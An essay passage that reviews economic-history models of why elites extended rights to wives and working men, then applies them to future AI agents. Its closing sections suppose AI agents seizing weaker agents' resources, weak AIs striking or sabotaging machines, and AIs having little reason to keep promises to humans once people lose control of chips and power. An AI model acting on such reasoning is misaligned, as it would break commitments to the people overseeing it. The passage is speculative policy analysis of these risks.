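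There is evidence against a competing explanation, that employers and husbands wanted wives to earn money. By the end of the century, only 13 percent of married women in England and fewer than 5 percent in the United States were in the labour force. Doepke and Tertilt also cite Roberts, who found that more women worked for pay in the states that had not passed these laws.

The evidence is mostly about timing. Doepke and Tertilt ran no regressions of their own, and many things besides schooling changed in both countries during the 19th century. The earliest reforms fit their model less well, since England let some separated mothers seek custody of young children in 1839, when few English children went to school. Supporters of reform also tended to argue that the laws would protect a minority of women from irresponsible husbands, whereas in the model the laws change every marriage.

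Rich fathers could instead protect their own daughters through marriage settlements and trusts, without giving rights to anyone else's daughters. A law may also achieve little if the men who must follow it gain nothing from it. Turkey's 1926 civil code, based on Swiss law, greatly improved women's legal position, but Doepke and Tertilt report that rural families carried on much as before.

### Giving people the vote to prevent a revolution

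In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites gave working men the vote because they feared revolution and could not otherwise credibly promise to share their wealth.

In a small example of their argument, a poor person earns 3 credits per period, or 5 if the government taxes the rich. A revolution would give each poor person 4.5 credits per period from then on, but the poor can revolt only during a crisis. They value each period at 0.9 times the one before, so revolution is worth 45 credits to each of them. The vote is worth 50, because the poor are a majority and can use it to tax the rich in every period.

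The elite would rather keep power and pay the poor 5 credits only during crises. If crises come in one period out of ten, that offer is worth 33.8 credits to the poor, because the payments will soon stop. The poor would revolt rather than accept it, so the elite give them the vote. If crises come in four periods out of five, the same offer is worth 46.4 credits, and the poor accept it without gaining any power.

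This leads to the surprising prediction that groups which can threaten the elite almost all the time are less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use it to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state in the 19th century, before it became a real democracy. They posted a correction to their paper in 2018, but the two cases in the example do not depend on the paper's exact formula.

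Their historical evidence comes from Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Introducing parliamentary reform in 1831, British prime minister Earl Grey told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, which raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Germany and Sweden became full democracies amid the unrest at the end of the First World War.

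Acemoglu and Robinson think changing values explain these reforms poorly, because Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before Germany and Sweden acted on them. They make an exception for British women, who won the vote in 1918 and 1928, and attribute that success mostly to changing attitudes. Suffragettes had bombed railway stations, but they posed no serious threat of revolution.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back, but sometimes it can. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but a law of 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year. Fear can also lead the powerful to exclude people instead of admitting them, as Louisiana's landowners did when they thought they might lose elections. The elite in the model cannot disarm the poor, so the model cannot be used to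 predict when an elite would choose repression.

### A test using the Swing riots

Between August 1830 and early 1831, English farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots, named after the fictional Captain Swing, whose name they signed on threatening letters. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved Grey's reform bill by 302 votes to 301. Grey needed a larger majority to get it through the House of Lords, so he called an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform.

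In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) used the 1831 election to test whether violence made voters support reform. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared those counts with the share of seats won by Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform. That share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831.

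They estimated the effect in three ways:

- Comparing constituencies with similar politics, economies and voting rules, they found that each additional riot raised the reformers' share by 0.47 percentage points.
- Matching constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, they found a difference of 11 to 16 points.
- The riots began near Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads. Each extra day's walk from Sevenoaks meant about one riot fewer and 2.6 points less for the reformers, which implies an effect of about 2.5 points per riot.

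The third method matters because riots might have been more common in places that were already turning towards reform, or away from it. Distance by road from Sevenoaks is less likely to have affected votes other than through the riots. As a check, Aidt and Franck looked at the 1830 election, held before most of the riots, and found no link between its results and where the riots later occurred.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The average constituency had between nine and ten riots nearby. At 0.47 points each, these account for about a third of the reformers' gain, although Aidt and Franck put the share at about half. At 2.5 points each, they account for 24 points, well over the whole gain, which implies that reformers would have lost ground without the riots. The margin of error on the 2.5-point estimate runs from about 0.4 to 4.6 points per riot, which includes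 0.47.

Members of Parliament seem to have responded differently from voters. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck studied the Commons vote of March 1831 and found that peaceful campaigning and political self-interest mattered, violence in towns had some influence, and violence in the countryside had none. Fear may have helped reform pass one stage without being the main reason anyone proposed it.

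The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. The new voters were mostly property owners, and the rioters did not get the vote. Aidt and Franck suggest that existing voters wanted to satisfy middle-class reformers who might otherwise have led the labourers in a revolution. A threat from the weakest can thus lower the threshold for rights enough to include the people just above them, but not the weakest themselves.

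### Giving people the vote to get better government

Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that part of the elite could gain from extending the vote even if nobody threatened them. British politicians spent a lot of public money on favours for the people whose votes they needed. With more voters, each favour had to be smaller, so politicians did better by promising things that benefited everyone.

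Suppose ten people have the vote and the government has 60 credits to spend. Six of the ten always support the same party, so politicians compete for the other four by offering them 15 credits each. The government could instead build a sewer worth 10 credits to every voter, but the four who decide elections prefer the favours. If the electorate grows to 30, of whom 12 decide elections, the favours would shrink to 5 credits each, so politicians promise the sewer instead. Six of the original ten voters gain 10 credits each and the other four lose 5 each, so a majority of the ten supports extending the vote.

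The six know their own positions, so uncertainty plays no part in their decision. Uncertainty would strengthen the case, because a voter with a four in ten chance of receiving favours would expect 6 credits from favours and 10 from the sewer.

Britain's cities badly needed sewers. In the 1830s life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years, more than ten years below the national figure, and a cholera epidemic killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. Disease spread from poor districts to rich ones. Between 1790 and 1890 local government's share of public spending rose from 17 to 41 percent, and much of the increase paid for clean water, drains and paved roads.

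Lizzeri and Persico also point out that spending on poor relief fell after 1820, from 2 percent of national income to less than 1 percent for most of the century. This fall is hard to explain if the elite extended the vote in 1832 as a promise to share its wealth with the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson's best evidence of redistribution comes later. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the Liberal government of 1906–1914 introduced pensions and unemployment insurance. The public-goods explanation may therefore fit the 1832 reform better, while the threat of revolution may better explain the later reforms, when working men gained the vote.

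Lizzeri and Persico do not rule out that fear played a part. Their model shows that a majority of the elite could have supported reform without fear, but rising local spending after a reform doesn't prove that people voted for the reform to get that spending.

Parties can also widen the vote to gain allies, as when the smaller group of strong agents in an earlier example needed the two weakest agents to remain voters. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli may have widened the vote for this reason in 1867. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt it, because his reform increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the towns and only 45 percent in the countryside, where his party was strong. The Conservatives lost the next election.

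### Giving people the vote to attract workers

In *The Evolution of Suffrage Institutions in the New World* (2005), Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff compared voting rules across the Americas and argued that the vote spread earlier where labour was scarce and wealth was more equal. New states on the US frontier wanted settlers and led the way in dropping property requirements, while many Latin American countries kept wealth or literacy tests for longer.

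The settlers could choose where to live, which gave them bargaining power before they arrived. Scarce labour did not help people who could not leave, such as the slaves whom Caribbean planters bought when they were short of workers. Even the frontier states offered rights mainly to white men, since most excluded women and many excluded free Black men. This kind of comparison also cannot easily separate the effects of scarce labour and equality, because places with plenty of land and few workers tend to have both.

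### Comparing the explanations

| Why the powerful agreed | When rights should widen | Where | Who should gain them | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They might fall themselves | When falling becomes more likely | Where people often change rank | People in positions they might occupy | None of these studies tests it |
| They care about descendants and want other families to educate children (Doepke and Tertilt) | When education pays more | Where schooling is spreading | Wives | Timing of laws and debates in Britain and the United States |
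| They fear revolution (Acemoglu and Robinson; Aidt and Franck) | During crises, if crises are rare | In unequal societies | People who could start or lead a revolt | Histories of four countries; the Swing riots |
| They want public services instead of patronage (Lizzeri and Persico) | When shared services become more valuable | In fast-growing cities | Enough new voters to make favours too costly | British public spending |
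| They need workers (Engerman and Sokoloff) | When labour is scarce | On frontiers, where wealth is more equal | Workers who could go elsewhere | Voting rules across the Americas |

The strongest statistical evidence comes from the Swing riots, but it concerns one election. The married women's property laws are the clearest case against the uncertainty explanation, because the men who passed them could not become wives. Voters' uncertainty about their own position may have mattered more in ending property requirements for male voters, and testing this would require measuring how often voters' families lost their property.

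All these explanations also start from cases in which excluded groups gained rights. Researchers who looked only at those cases could easily overestimate how often education, riots or epidemics lead the powerful to share power.

### Whether AI agents have anything like daughters

In Doepke and Tertilt's model, a father wants to protect the weak because half of his children will be among them. An AI's successors will usually be stronger than it is, so an AI that cares about them has a reason to favour the strong.

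But developers also make smaller, cheaper versions of their models, and an AI might care about those. Suppose a risk-neutral agent in case 1, where taking wastes credits, is certain to stay strong but cares equally about ten copies of itself, eight strong and two weak, each in a separate group. The weak copies are 20 percent of what it cares about, which is above the break-even point of 15.8 percent, so it prefers a capability-blind rule for all the groups.

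An AI agent would do better with a rule that protected only its own copies than with a general one, just as a rich father could use a trust to protect only his own daughters. A developer could probably label its models so that others could recognise them. Fathers had a stronger reason to want a general law, because they could not arrange whom all their descendants would marry. AI agents would have a similar reason only if they depended on agents that belong to others.

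Strong agents might have a reason to protect weak ones if weak agents spend their credits on something everyone uses. Suppose each of eight strong agents controls a weak agent that has 2 credits and would spend them on improving shared software. Each credit spent this way is worth 0.2 credits to every strong agent. A strong agent that seizes its weak agent's 2 credits loses only 0.4 credits' worth of software improvements, so without a rule against seizure, all eight do it. Under such a rule, each strong agent would give up 2 credits but gain 3.2 from the improvements all eight weak agents pay for, so all eight would vote for it. If each credit spent on software were worth only 0.1 to each strong agent, each would gain only 1.6 and vote against the rule.

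The value of the software plays the same role here as the return to education in Doepke and Tertilt's model. But men could not educate other people's children themselves, whereas a strong agent might be better than a weak one at improving the software. The strong agent would then be better off if strong agents took the credits and agreed to spend them on the software.

### Whether the weak could threaten the strong

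Assadi suggested that weak AIs might go on strike or destroy their own machines. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the duration of such a threat also matters. Agents that could always do damage might receive regular transfers of resources, which amount to a floor rule. If they can do damage only for a short time, they have more reason to insist on a permanent arrangement, and the strong have more reason to grant it.

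People may be in this second position while they still control the chips and power plants that AIs need. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, the AIs would have little reason to keep a promise once people lost that control. The vote was a stronger commitment than a promise because it let poor people set taxes after the crisis had passed. A property right doesn't give its owner that power over future rules. To protect people as the vote did, an agreement would have to leave them in control of something the AIs could not later take or replace.

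The Swing riots suggest another danger for the weakest. Suppose that in a group of ten, two weak agents can do serious damage only if three stronger ones help them. The other five could protect those three and keep robbing the two.

### Whether the strong would need the weak

Frontier states had to attract settlers because they couldn't create them, whereas a developer can copy an AI as many times as its chips allow. If chips are scarce and workers are not, competition will improve the terms offered to chip owners. An agent that owns no chips could still benefit if several owners wanted its particular skills, it could move between them, and they could not copy it.

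Shared dangers could give the strong a reason to protect the weak, as cholera did in British cities. An attacker that breaks into a weak agent's machine might use it to reach a strong agent, so the strong might pay for everyone's security. They could also disconnect the weak or shut them down. Lizzeri and Persico's argument for extending the vote applies only if the strong need a wider electorate to get the protection they want. If strong agents can agree on security among themselves, they don't need to give the weak a vote.

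### How far the comparison with people goes

The biggest difference is capability. Women and labourers lacked rights, schooling and money, but they had much the same abilities as the people who excluded them. The share of English children attending school rose from a minority to a majority within about 50 years. Working men could organise a strike, fight in a revolution or serve in government. Admitting excluded groups gave employers educated workers and politicians new supporters.

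AI generations may differ in capability far more than human groups do. Once newer models had overtaken GPT-5, no amount of schooling would have made the same set of weights a leading model again. If the gaps between later generations are larger, a weak agent may be unable to do useful work or cause damage, whatever rights it receives.

Human families also mix the strong and the weak without anyone designing it. A man in 1870 could not choose to have only sons, and his daughters' prospects depended on laws that covered everyone else's daughters too. AI developers, by contrast, can decide which models to build, keep running and connect to one another. They could create the kind of dependence that helped married women, or build agents that never depend on weaker ones.
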